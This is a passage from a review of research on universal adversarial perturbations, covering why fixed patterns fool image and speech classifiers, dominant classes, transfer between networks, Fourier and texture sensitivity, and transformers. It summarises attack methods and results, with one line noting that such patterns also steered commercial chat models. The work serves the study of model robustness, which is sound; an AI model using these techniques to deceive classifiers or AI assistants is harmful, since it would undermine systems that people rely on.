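The entropy is high when activity is spread over many units and low when a few dominate. They compared clean images, the same images with a targeted universal perturbation, and the perturbation alone, using Zhang and colleagues' attack.

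On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in the early layers. In the middle layers, some perturbed images had lower entropy than the clean ones, and in the deep layers the two groups separated clearly. The perturbation alone also had low entropy in the deep layers, and the entropy of the perturbed images stayed close to it. Sun and colleagues found much the same in six other networks and concluded that a few dominant features from the perturbation take over the prediction.

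The gradual onset is the most useful part of this finding. A pattern that changes each pixel value by at most ten steps does not dominate the photograph in the first layers, so the network must amplify it in later ones. The drop in entropy in the deep layers is weaker evidence, because a network that assigns an image to one class with near certainty is likely to have concentrated activity just before the output anyway. Entropy also does not identify which units are active, so two layers can have equal entropy with entirely different active units. Scaling up all the activations lowers it too. Correlating the activations layer by layer would test more directly whether the perturbation's own features come to dominate.

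Per-image perturbations may work differently inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* counts active features in a ResNet-18 using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into many features, only a few of which are normally active at once. An attack that takes repeated gradient steps increased the number of active features by 10% to 40% in the first layers, and to 2.8 times the normal number in the last group of layers. FGSM, which takes a single step, left the number in that last group almost unchanged. Many active features under per-image perturbations and a few dominant units under universal ones would fit the contrast that Zhang and colleagues draw. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different measures on different networks.

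### Training on unrelated photographs

Zhang and colleagues predicted from their account that if photographs are only a background the perturbation has to overcome, it should hardly matter which photographs an attacker uses to compute the perturbation.

They tested this with targeted perturbations at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 10. Each of 1,000 steps adjusts the perturbation to raise the target class's logit on 32 photographs. Once the target's logit exceeds every other class's by 10 on a photograph, that photograph no longer contributes, so easy cases don't dominate the optimisation. They repeated this for eight target classes, using photographs from ImageNet and, separately, from MS-COCO and Pascal VOC, which show everyday objects, and Places365, which shows scenes. The table gives the average share of ImageNet test images that each network assigned to the target class.

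| Training photographs | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| MS-COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

The fooling rates were even closer. Perturbations trained on Pascal VOC fooled VGG-16 on 92.2% of the images, and those trained on ImageNet fooled it on 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues take the small differences as evidence that images act like noise.

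Some failures are not visible in the averages. For the target class "fig" on VGG-19, the success rate was 74.4% with ImageNet photographs but 24.3% with Places365. The Places365 perturbation still fooled the network on 94.3% of the images, so it disrupted the network as well as the ImageNet one did, but it mostly led to other classes.

The kind of photograph also matters when the training set is small. The next table gives the results on VGG-16 with training sets of different sizes. Each cell gives the fooling rate, followed by the share of images classified as the target class.

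| Number of photographs | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.1% / 66.0% | 41.9% / 0.7% |
| 100 | 92.3% / 78.7% | 78.2% / 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 93.6% / 81.6% | 92.8% / 81.7% |

If photographs were interchangeable noise, ten from one collection should work about as well as ten from the other. Ten photographs don't seem varied enough to make up for the difference in content between the collections, though a thousand do.

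The prediction also does little to distinguish this account from the geometric ones. If most natural photographs share the same vulnerable directions, an attacker should be able to find them with photographs from any large collection. Zhang and colleagues argue against the geometric reading because the 2016 algorithm, which works with decision boundaries, does badly with substitute photographs. It reached 28.2% on GoogLeNet, compared with 76.8% for their own method with MS-COCO. But that algorithm is a weak optimiser even with ImageNet photographs, so its failure may have nothing to do with geometry. A method that never uses the boundary can also still find directions where the boundary curves around the images.

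### Why actual noise is a poor substitute

Zhang and colleagues also computed perturbations for the target "sea lion" on VGG-19 using plain white images or Gaussian noise as the background instead of photographs.

| Training background | Fooling rate | Sent to "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO photographs | 92.7% | 72.3% |
| White images | 37.0% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.5% | 0.0% |

The perturbation trained on white images looked much like the successful ones, and VGG-19 classified it as the target class, sea lion, when it was the only input. But it had almost no targeted effect when added to photographs. A pattern can therefore contain the target's features, in the sense of Zhang and colleagues, without being a universal perturbation. It must also keep its effect when added to a photograph, and in this experiment only perturbations trained on photographs did. The perturbation trained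 on Gaussian noise lacked even the target's features. VGG-19 classified it as a zebra, perhaps because the perturbation was striped.

Photographs are noise in the sense that they interfere with the perturbation's signal and have little effect on the output once that signal dominates. But they are structured, and the perturbation has to be optimized to withstand the kind of interference they cause.

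The background does not have to mean anything to a person, however. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) started with uniform grey images containing a little random noise. They used a per-image attack to change each one until the network confidently assigned it to a random class, then trained a universal perturbation on the results. This perturbation, trained without photographs, fooled VGG-16 on 94.5% of ImageNet images, about the same as the 94.3% that Zhang and colleagues reached with ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-152 it fooled the network on 73.2% of images, compared with 90.1% for Zhang and colleagues' perturbation.

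A background thus seems useful if it activates the network's class features, whether or not it looks like anything recognizable. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports a consistent result. In its experiments with ten backgrounds of each kind, backgrounds with semantic content considerably improved two earlier methods that had relied on random noise.

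### Whose features are they?

If a perturbation contained the features of a sea lion in the ordinary sense, any accurate network should detect them. Zhang and colleagues tested each network's "sea lion" perturbation on the other four networks. The VGG-19 perturbation made VGG-16 classify 44.5% of images as "sea lion", and the VGG-16 perturbation made VGG-19 do so for 13.7%. For every other pair of networks, the figure was between 0.01% and 1.63%, where an even spread over 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The same perturbations still changed those networks' predictions on 35% to 60% of images, so they contain something that disrupts other networks but that those networks rarely classify as a sea lion.

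The features are therefore largely specific to the network for which the perturbation was computed. Park and colleagues found signs of this even between networks of the same design. They computed targeted perturbations on one ResNet-18 and tested them on another, trained from a different random starting point. Universal perturbations transferred much less well than per-image ones for every class, and the same was true on a VGG-16. Transfer is not always near zero, however, since the patterns of Lu and colleagues also produced a chosen target in commercial chat models.

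Li and colleagues call universal perturbations "robust" features, in contrast to the non-robust features of per-image ones. They mean that a universal perturbation keeps its effect when the image behind it changes. Ilyas and colleagues use the word differently. Park and colleagues note that in this second sense, a small perturbation, whether universal or per-image, can exploit essentially only non-robust features.

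## Why do most fooled images land in the same few classes?

An untargeted perturbation only has to change a network's prediction, yet it usually sends most of the images it fools into one or a few dominant classes. This happens partly because a fixed pattern tends to raise the same class's logit on every image. Experiments on a speech network suggest that the network responds unusually strongly to the dominant class's features. It is still unknown why the network responds so strongly to that class rather than another.

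### How concentrated the predictions are

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed the effect in their first paper, when they graphed how the perturbation changed GoogLeNet's predictions. Each point is a class, and an arrow runs from class i to class j if the perturbation makes GoogLeNet classify most of class i's images as class j. The graph splits into separate clusters, and in each cluster nearly all the arrows point to a single class.

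*Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, a small replication from 2022, drew a similar graph for the VOC2012 photographs, with arrows weighted by the number of images. A few labels again stood out. Labels from the same category, such as cat and dog, were also strongly linked to each other, so the original image still had some influence on its new label.

Stronger attacks can concentrate the predictions further. Ye and colleagues measured this on ImageNet for their own untargeted perturbations, and the table gives their results, with class names from the standard ImageNet numbering. The three DeiT networks are vision transformers. Without a perturbation, each class would receive about 0.1% of the images.

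| Network | Most common class | Share of images in it | Share in the top five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | pillow | 35.2% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | brain coral | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| VGG-16 | brain coral | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| VGG-19 | brain coral | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50 | bubble | 51.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-152 | theatre curtain | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-Ti | spider web | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| DeiT-S | strainer | 63.8% | 74.1% |
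| DeiT-B | umbrella | 79.3% | 81.1% |

On all nine networks, the most common class was also the one the network assigned to the perturbation alone.

### Why there should be a dominant class at all

In a linear classifier, a long enough perturbation sends every image to the same class. With a shorter one, the resulting class also depends on the image. A photograph of a cat may already have a high logit for "dog", so a moderate increase can be enough to make that logit the highest. This would produce several dominant classes, each taking images from classes that resemble it. Deep networks are not linear, but Jetley and colleagues found that a step along a vulnerable direction changes a class's logit by a similar amount on most images.

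The 2016 algorithm probably strengthens the effect. At each step, it pushes the perturbed image across the nearest class boundary, so a class with a small early lead can extend that lead. If the perturbation has already raised the logit of "brain coral", for example, the next image starts closer to the boundary with that class, and the next step is more likely to cross it.

However, fooled images don't always land in one dominant class. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, attacked networks that sort chest X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia", using a test set with 270 images of each. A pattern that pushed every image into one class could change only about half the predictions, as happened with VGG-16 and VGG-19, where the fooling rates were close to 50%. But the pattern for Inception V3 changed 81.7%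 of the predictions, so it must have switched many from normal to pneumonia and many others from pneumonia to normal, which no single vector can do to a linear classifier.

### Do dominant classes fill more of the input space?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conjectured that dominant labels "occupy large regions in the image space". If so, a perturbed image would be more likely to land in one of these regions simply because they are larger.

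*Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* tests this conjecture on VGG-16, using a perturbation that made the model classify 90.1% of all images as "brain coral". If the share of images assigned to a class depended only on the size of its region, the "brain coral" region would have to be larger than the other 999 combined, and random noise should also send most of the images it fools there. The researchers added random noise that changed the prediction on 42.7% of images, but the model then classified only 50 of the 50,000 images as brain coral. They acknowledge that they simplified the conjecture by linking frequency strictly to region size.

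Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network that sorts short sound recordings, rather than images, into twelve classes: ten spoken words, "unknown" and "silence". Each recording is a list of 16,000 values between −1 and 1. To sample the whole input space, they drew one million such lists at random, with every value equally likely. The network classified all of them as "silence", which was never a dominant class in their other experiments.

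None of the million samples fell in the other eleven classes, so together those classes almost certainly fill less than about four millionths of the space. A class can therefore be dominant even if it fills almost none of the space, which rules out the most literal reading of the conjecture.

But results on uniform noise are weak evidence about the regions near real speech. A random list of this kind typically has an ℓ2 length of √(16,000/3), or about 73, and is at least roughly that far from any recording of speech. The universal perturbations had a length of at most 0.1, about 1/700 of that. The network may even have classified the noise correctly, since it sounds like static and "silence" in this dataset normally includes background noise. So the dominant classes could still take up most of the space that a small perturbation can reach from real recordings, particularly along the directions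 that many recordings share.

The VGG-16 test is closer to the images but mainly explores random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to any shared ones. Random noise did favour the dominant class in COVID-Net, a network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia (Hirano, Koga and Takemoto, 2020, *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*). Untargeted perturbations made both versions of the network classify almost every X-ray as COVID-19. Random noise of the same size also raised the share of training images classified as COVID-19 to between 9.5% and 18.7%, although only 1.1% of them showed the disease. The size of a class's region near the images may therefore contribute in some networks, even if it does not explain "brain coral".

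### Sensitivity to some classes more than others

Vadillo and colleagues propose instead that the network is more sensitive to the features of some classes than others. They tested this on the speech network, a small convolutional network with 85.5% accuracy. They computed ten universal perturbations from 100 recordings per class, using an audio version of the 2016 algorithm. They call a class dominant if it receives at least a third of the misread recordings, whereas an even spread over the eleven wrong classes would give each 9%.

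In nine of the ten runs, "left", "unknown" or both were the dominant classes. In the other run, 92% of the misread recordings were classified as "up". The researchers then modified the algorithm so that it could not step across the boundaries of forbidden classes. The table shows the results.

| Forbidden classes | Dominant classes in the ten runs | Mean fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | "left" and/or "unknown" in 9, "up" in 1 | 37.9% |
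| "left" | "unknown" in 9, "up" in 1 | 34.9% |
| "left" and "unknown" | "up" in 7, "right" in 2, "go" in 1 | 33.8% |

Forbidding the usual dominant classes made other classes dominant and lowered the fooling rate by only four percentage points. A perturbation can therefore push images into any of several classes nearly as effectively. Vadillo and colleagues suggest that preventing any class from dominating could make attacks stronger, because a perturbation almost never fools recordings that are already in the dominant class. These runs don't test that idea, since each still had a dominant class.

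They also tracked three quantities as the algorithm built each unrestricted pattern: the fooling rate, the share of recordings sent to the dominant class, and the network's confidence in that class when given the pattern alone. On average, the correlation was 0.87 between the fooling rate and the dominant class's share, 0.91 between that share and the confidence, and 0.79 between the fooling rate and the confidence. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because all three quantities tend to rise as the optimisation proceeds, which would make them correlate even if they were otherwise unconnected. Every recording sent to the dominant class also counts towards the fooling rate.

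A second experiment avoids this problem. For each class, Vadillo and colleagues optimised 100 patterns solely to make the network as confident as possible that each pattern itself belonged to that class. They used no recordings in the optimisation, then added the patterns to real recordings.

| Class the pattern should resemble | Mean fooling rate | Share of misread recordings sent to that class | Network's accuracy on that class |
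|---|---|---|---|
| left | 32.6% | 96% | 89.8% |
| unknown | 30.3% | 95% | 66.4% |
| up | 25.5% | 93% | 92.0% |
| stop | 25.1% | 92% | 93.7% |
| no | 23.5% | 93% | 74.6% |
| right | 23.3% | 92% | 88.6% |
| go | 23.0% | 92% | 77.4% |
| down | 22.6% | 87% | 80.8% |
| off | 21.6% | 92% | 81.6% |
| on | 19.5% | 88% | 87.1% |
| silence | 17.9% | 84% | 99.5% |
| yes | 16.9% | 83% | 94.0% |

The two classes that usually dominated are at the top of the ranking, and "up", which most often replaced them, comes third. The ranking is less useful further down, because "right" and "go" became dominant in some runs and "stop" never did. Still, the experiment identified the three most common destinations without using recordings or an untargeted attack, which is good evidence for unequal sensitivity.

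The same method may not work on large image classifiers. For example, the "sea lion" pattern that Zhang and colleagues trained on white images had almost no targeted effect on photographs. A pattern apparently has to do more than resemble its target class to make a 1,000-class network choose that class.

### The shared directions lead to the same classes

Vadillo and colleagues also looked for dominant classes in the geometry of the speech network. As in the earlier studies of boundary normals, they computed a DeepFool perturbation for each recording and extracted the leading singular vectors. They did this after converting the sounds into the network's input, a compact description of the frequencies present at each moment. In the raw sound values, the perturbations had little more in common than random noise.

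Random combinations of up to the first 100 singular vectors, scaled to a length typical of the universal perturbations, fooled the network on about 48% of recordings. When the researchers took the singular vectors from random noise instead, the rate was 17%.

They then used each singular vector alone as a perturbation. For 84% of the first 50 vectors, more than half of the misread recordings went to "left" or "unknown", and for 62%, more than 80% did. With the singular vectors of random noise, only 32% sent more than half to these two classes. The directions that many recordings share therefore lead mostly to the dominant classes.

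Vadillo and colleagues leave open how this geometric result relates to their sensitivity explanation, but strong sensitivity to one class's features may explain why the boundary normals line up. If the network is very sensitive to the features of "left", the gradient of the "left" logit is long, which tends to bring the boundary with "left" close to many recordings. DeepFool will then often choose that boundary. Its steps will share a large component along the gradient of "left", provided this gradient points in a similar direction for different recordings, and the leading singular vectors will capture that component. Measuring the length of each class's gradient would test this explanation directly.

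### What the perturbation contains besides the dominant class

*Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* attributes dominance to the perturbation's strong influence on the logits. The class with the highest logit for the perturbation alone is also predicted for most perturbed images. This fits the results of Vadillo and colleagues, but does not explain why the optimisation arrives at that class. Optimising for dominance does not seem to work best. On ResNet-152, maximising the similarity between the logits for the perturbation and those for the perturbed image gave a fooling rate of 80.2%, compared with 90.2% when the researchers only pushed the perturbed image's logits away from those of the clean image.

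Some photographs resist several different perturbations. Five perturbations computed for VGG-16 each left about 1,280 to 1,440 of the 50,000 images with their original class. Any two perturbations had more than 1,000 of these images in common, whereas chance would give fewer than 40. The resistant photographs tended to have more edges or repeated patterns, which supports the earlier suggestion that some images have features strong enough to compete with the perturbation's.

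The pattern can also contain features of several classes at once. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son show a perturbation that DenseNet-121 classifies as a safe. When they cut out parts of it and enlarged them, the network classified the pieces as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. A classifier has to assign some class to any input, so varied labels alone are weak evidence that the pattern contains features of those classes.

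Better evidence comes from a method that trains the perturbation on pieces of itself instead of photographs. The method adds random noise to the unfinished perturbation, crops and enlarges parts of the result, and optimises the perturbation to disrupt the network's processing of those parts. On five standard networks, the finished perturbations had an average fooling rate of 90.0%, compared with 88.0% for the best earlier method that used no photographs. Rotating, rescaling or shuffling the training inputs improved the results when the inputs were these pieces but worsened them when the inputs were plain noise. The pieces therefore seem to contain structure that the network processes somewhat like the content of a photograph. If so, the dominant class would be the strongest of several signals in the perturbation.

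### Why these classes and not others?

Hirano and colleagues suggest that an attack may push images into rare classes because fewer images already belong to them, and an image that keeps its prediction isn't fooled. In their skin-lesion test set, common moles make up 67% of the images, so classifying every image as a common mole would fool at most about a third of them. The perturbation for Inception V3 instead sent most images to two rare classes, which make up 3% and 1% of the set. Likewise, COVID-19 was by far the rarest class in COVID-Net's data.

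Rarity can explain why an attack avoids a very common class, but often not which of the other classes the images land in. Vascular lesions were almost as rare as the rarest skin class, but they were not the dominant wrong label. On retinal scans, where all four classes were equally common, most images still landed in one class, which differed between Inception V3 and ResNet-50. ImageNet's validation set also has the same number of images in every class, so rarity cannot explain why fooled images land in "brain coral".

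Sensitivity is a better explanation there. Ye and colleagues computed targeted perturbations for VGG-16, using "brain coral" and ten randomly chosen classes as targets. The perturbation for "brain coral" made the network assign 93.7% of images to that class, while the others succeeded on between 72.7% and 83.7%. As in the speech network, the class that dominates when no target is chosen is also an unusually easy target. Many of the dominant ImageNet classes, such as brain coral, spider web and strainer, have a distinctive repeated texture, which a faint pattern covering the whole image could perhaps imitate. But these examples were not chosen to test that idea, and "pillow" fits it less well.

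The dominant class depends on the images used to build the perturbation as well as on the network's sensitivity. In the 2021 data-free attack paper, perturbations trained on photographs from a single class usually produced the same dominant class across repeated runs, but switching to photographs from another class changed it. Several classes are probably almost equally good destinations, and the training images determine which one dominates. The speech experiments support this explanation, since forbidding the two most common classes made the attack only slightly less effective.

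None of this explains why the sensitivity is unequal. "Unknown" covers many different words, which may explain why a wide range of sounds would be close to it. That explanation doesn't apply to the single word "left". It is as common in the test set as the other words, and the network recognises it about as accurately as "right", yet patterns that resemble "left" fool the network much more often. Vadillo and colleagues propose identifying the features in the data that make the network confident in each class, which might show how "left" differs.

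## How much comes from the architecture?

The features a classifier relies on depend on both its training photographs and how its layers process them. Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Some researchers argue that this design makes a network sensitive to repeated patterns such as stripes. There is good evidence that the architecture influences what a universal perturbation looks like, but probably no particular architecture is needed for one to exist, since networks of very different designs are vulnerable.

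### Why shared weights favour stripes

A Fourier basis image is a pattern of evenly spaced stripes with smooth transitions. In an image of N by N pixels, its brightness at column x and row y is

cos(2π(ux + vy)/N),

where u is the number of cycles across the width and v the number down the height. Adding up such patterns, with suitable strengths and shifts, can produce any image. Patterns with few cycles (low frequencies) make up the broad areas of light and dark, and patterns with many cycles (high frequencies) make up the fine detail. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest stripes have 112 cycles, so that every other pixel is bright.

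A convolutional layer computes each output value from a small window of pixels, with the same weights at every position. If the input is striped, every window contains the same stripes, only shifted. The output therefore has stripes with the same spacing, and only their strength and position can change. Take a single row of pixels and a filter with the weights −1, 2 and −1. Applied to stripes of the form cos(θn), where n is the pixel's position, it gives

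−cos(θ(n − 1)) + 2cos(θn) − cos(θ(n + 1)) = (2 − 2cos θ) · cos(θn).

The filter multiplies a uniform row by 0, stripes that repeat every four pixels by 2, and stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel by 4.

Tsuzuku and Sato extend this to a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a given frequency by its own factors, so a stack without activation functions most amplifies a single frequency in some mix of colours. This still holds with skip connections or normalisation layers. With average pooling, or filters that skip positions, the most amplified input combines a few frequencies. The proof assumes the image wraps around at its edges and does not cover ReLU units or max pooling.

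Khrulkov and Oseledets searched for the patterns that a hidden layer amplifies most, and the argument from convolution could explain why those patterns are striped. But it explains why one pattern works on most images only by assuming that the network is nearly linear, and a linear network responds to a pattern in the same way on every image, with or without convolutions.

### A single frequency as a universal perturbation

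Real networks are not linear, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the prediction directly. They added one Fourier pattern at a time to a batch of images and recorded the fooling rate, which requires only the predicted labels. For ImageNet, they chose the frequency with the highest average fooling rate across four networks. The table compares that frequency with random noise and with whichever of the 2016 patterns worked best on each network.

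| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, ℓ∞ ≤ 10 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| One Fourier pattern, ℓ∞ ≤ 10 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Best 2016 pattern, ℓ∞ ≤ 10 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| One Fourier pattern, ℓ∞ ≤ 20 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

At the same size limit, a pattern described by two whole numbers fooled networks between two thirds and four fifths as often as an optimised pattern borrowed from another network. It was still much less effective than patterns used on the network they were built for. On the smaller CIFAR images, where each network had its own best frequency, the fooling rate reached 82% for CIFAR-10 and 96% for CIFAR-100.

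The CIFAR networks were sensitive to hundreds of frequencies. This fits the earlier finding that one network has many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations, since different Fourier patterns are perpendicular to one another. The sensitive frequencies were clustered because a small filter cannot respond very differently to stripes of nearly the same width.

Tsuzuku and Sato also trained a fully connected network, which doesn't force different positions to share weights, on the same small-image datasets. In most cases, it was not especially sensitive to any particular frequency. This is evidence that convolution contributes to the sensitivity, although the fully connected network could still have universal perturbations that look different.

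The training data mattered at least as much as the architecture. Adding the best Fourier pattern made a VGG network misread 96% of CIFAR-100 images. When trained on MNIST or on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the same architecture had a fooling rate of 0.1% or less, even though the limit on the perturbation's size was three times as high. A convolutional architecture is therefore not enough to make a network vulnerable to striped patterns like these.

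### Patterns made without any network

*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) takes its patterns from computer graphics. Perlin noise is a smooth random texture that artists use for natural-looking surfaces, and passing it through a sine function turns it into winding bands. Gabor noise consists of many copies of a small striped blob placed at random. Each type has only four adjustable parameters, and generating a pattern requires no access to the network.

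They tested 1,000 random patterns of each type on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16. They measured the share of photographs that the network then misclassified, including those it already got wrong. For Inception v3, this share was 22.3% without any perturbation and 27.0% with typical random noise. The median Gabor pattern raised it to 49.1%, the median Perlin pattern to 57.7% and the best Perlin pattern to 73.2%. With that best pattern, VGG-19 misclassified 86.7% of the photographs and ResNet-50 misclassified 77.4%.

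Co and colleagues suggest that these patterns excite simple features that the networks detect in their early layers. This explanation rests on the resemblance between Gabor noise and the filters such layers typically learn, since the study measured nothing inside the networks. All the networks were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so either the design or the data could be responsible. Narrower bands made Perlin noise more effective but Gabor noise less effective, so no single stripe width worked best.

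The experiment is more informative about other explanations. Most Perlin patterns caused errors on more than half of the photographs, yet about 80% of the patterns sent no more than a tenth of the photographs to any one class. A pattern can evidently cause many errors without having a strongly dominant class. The network misread some photographs under nearly every pattern and others under almost none. A photograph's sensitivity to Perlin noise correlated at about 0.9 with its sensitivity to Gabor noise. Photographs that the network misreads even without added noise inflate this figure, but it suggests that whether a pattern causes an error depends on the photograph's distance from a decision boundary as well as on the pattern.

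Texture also matters for optimised patterns. In *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), changing the scale of the texture raised the fooling rate on ResNet50 from 66% to as much as 93% under an ℓ2 limit. The result does not explain why networks are sensitive to such textures.

### Are the effective patterns high-frequency?

Zhang, Benz and colleagues call universal perturbations a "strictly" high-frequency phenomenon in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021). They found that forcing the perturbations to be smooth made them much weaker. Removing the low frequencies weakened them far less, lowering the fooling rate on VGG-19 only from 94.4% to 90.1%.

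Tsuzuku and Sato had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly robust to the highest ones, and the 2016 patterns had a similar distribution. Much of this disagreement may come from different definitions of "high." The filter in the VGG-19 experiment removed only frequencies below 30 cycles in both directions, out of a possible 112, or about 7% of all frequencies. A "high-frequency" pattern could therefore still contain nearly everything that Tsuzuku and Sato would call middle.

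The same caution applies to another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which they combined the coarse part of one photograph with the fine part of another. People mostly see the coarse photograph in such a hybrid. VGG-19 assigned 20.4% of the hybrids to the class of the fine photograph and only 0.5% to the class of the coarse one. But the coarse part had fewer than about ten cycles in each direction and contained under 1% of the frequencies. VGG-19 classified only 10.6% of photographs correctly from the coarse part alone.

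Zhang and colleagues also found that photographs with a lot of fine, repeated detail, such as a peacock's feathers, were harder to fool. A universal perturbation targeted at "red panda" made the classifier label about 40% of the images in the most resistant classes as red pandas, compared with 100% in the least resistant. They report a cosine similarity of 0.68 between a ranking of the 1,000 classes by attack success and one by fine detail. This number is hard to interpret because two unrelated rankings would score about 0.75 unless the average rank were subtracted first.

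These experiments change the pattern or the photograph but not the network. They show that VGG-19 responds strongly to fine patterns, but they don't establish whether it does so because of its convolutions or because fine detail helped it classify the training photographs. The frequency-swapping experiment of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues supports the second explanation, because the vulnerable directions changed with the training images. Krishnamachari (2023) concludes in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that a model's sensitive frequencies depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

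### Changing the layers and keeping the data

Researchers have sometimes credited the architecture too quickly. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) reports that 100 photographs are enough to compute a strong pattern for ResNet-50, and concludes that universal perturbations depend more on the architecture than on the input data. But the network had already learned its weights from over a million photographs, and the number of images an attacker needs doesn't show how much those training photographs contributed.

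Training networks with different layers on the same data can separate the two influences. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) did this with CIFAR-10 in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. They compared ordinary convolutions, which have small filters and shared weights, to fully connected layers, convolutions with filters as wide as the image, and "locally connected" layers, which use small filters but have separate weights for each position. They then computed a separate perturbation for each image and measured the perturbations' frequencies.

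High frequencies were most prominent in the perturbations for ordinary convolutional networks, especially deep ones. Neither small windows nor shared weights alone had the same effect. Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the role of small windows with the Fourier uncertainty principle, under which a narrow filter must respond to a wide range of frequencies. For example, the three-weight filter above lets through every frequency except zero.

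They also showed that the layers affect what a network learns. They added a faint signal, at chosen frequencies, that revealed the class of every training and test image. All the designs could use a low-frequency signal. With a high-frequency signal, a linear network with three hidden layers of ordinary convolutions reached 98.5% accuracy. The locally connected version reached 54.7%, and the other two designs reached about 41%, little better than fully connected networks reach without any signal.

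This is the best causal evidence that convolution favours fine patterns. The effect did not appear on MNIST, whose digits contain little useful fine detail, so it also depends on the data. The alternatives to convolution were no safer under the per-image attack, which made all 18 networks with listed results, including vision transformers, misread at least 99.7% of images. Ortega Caro and colleagues did not test universal perturbations, so it is not yet known whether changing the layers alters those in the same way.

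### Transformers and mixers

Networks without ordinary convolutions provide another test. A vision transformer (ViT) splits an image into patches and passes information between them. An MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but it alternates between a small fully connected network that processes each patch and another that mixes information across patches. Both designs use the same weights for every patch. If shared weights shape the perturbation, its pattern should follow the grid of patches.

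In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) saw tiles in the universal perturbations for both the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. Kuvshinova and colleagues saw something similar with a sparse attack, which strongly changes only 5% of the pixels. For a ViT, the altered pixels formed a nearly regular grid along the borders between patches.

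Benz and colleagues also illustrated the effect by training small networks to tell an image with one vertical stripe from an image with one horizontal stripe. The perturbation for the convolutional network had stripes all over the image, while the one for a fully connected network had a single stripe in the centre, where the stripes were in the training images. The convolutional network can detect a stripe at any position, so an attacker can add stripes across the whole image. The perturbation that fooled it was also the smallest. Because the task had only two training images, it shows how the mechanism could work but not how much it contributes in a large classifier.

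The next table gives the success rates of their universal perturbations on ImageNet-type photographs, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10.

| Pattern computed on | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 93.9% | 32.7% | 95.7% | 46.4% | 37.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 42.1% | 84.8% | 95.6% | 41.6% | 31.7% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 16.6% | 14.9% | 98.6% | 43.3% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 13.5% | 11.6% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 63.3% |
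| ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 12.0% | 95.4% | 63.4% | 91.9% |

Each network is highly vulnerable to a pattern computed for it, so universal perturbations do not depend on ordinary convolutions. However, the patterns themselves vary with the network's design. The ResNet patterns have almost no effect on the transformers, adding only one to four percentage points to the 9.3% and 10.7% of clean photographs they already misclassify, if the success rates count all errors, as they do for the paper's other attacks. The transformers' patterns work much better against the ResNets. The transformers had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, though, and Benz and colleagues acknowledge that such differences are nearly impossible to rule out with publicly available models.

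Strangely, every pattern fools MLP-Mixer on more than 95% of photographs, wherever the pattern comes from. Per-image perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fooled Mixer-B/16 only 28.4% of the time, even with a higher size limit of 16. Benz and colleagues have no clear explanation. Such uniform rates suggest that the particular pattern hardly matters. If so, the Mixer may be fragile to any structured noise, or something may have gone wrong in the evaluation. A control with random noise of the same size would help distinguish these two explanations.

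The sparse attack's results are a reason not to compare "convolutional networks" with "transformers" as if each were a single type. The attack fooled three large ResNets on more than 94% of photographs, a ViT on 52.5% and another transformer, DeiT, on 43.4%. But the lowest rates, 37.1% and 15.2%, were for two EfficientNets, which are also convolutional. Kuvshinova and colleagues suggest that the EfficientNet design limits the gradients that an attack relies on. If so, the low rates may reflect a weakness of this attack rather than robustness.

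### Models that join images and text

CLIP's encoders turn images and captions into lists of numbers and are trained to place matching pairs close together. To classify a photograph, CLIP picks the class whose description has the list closest to the photograph's. Huang and colleagues computed their pattern without using any classes, by pushing the encoders' output for each perturbed photograph away from the output for the original.

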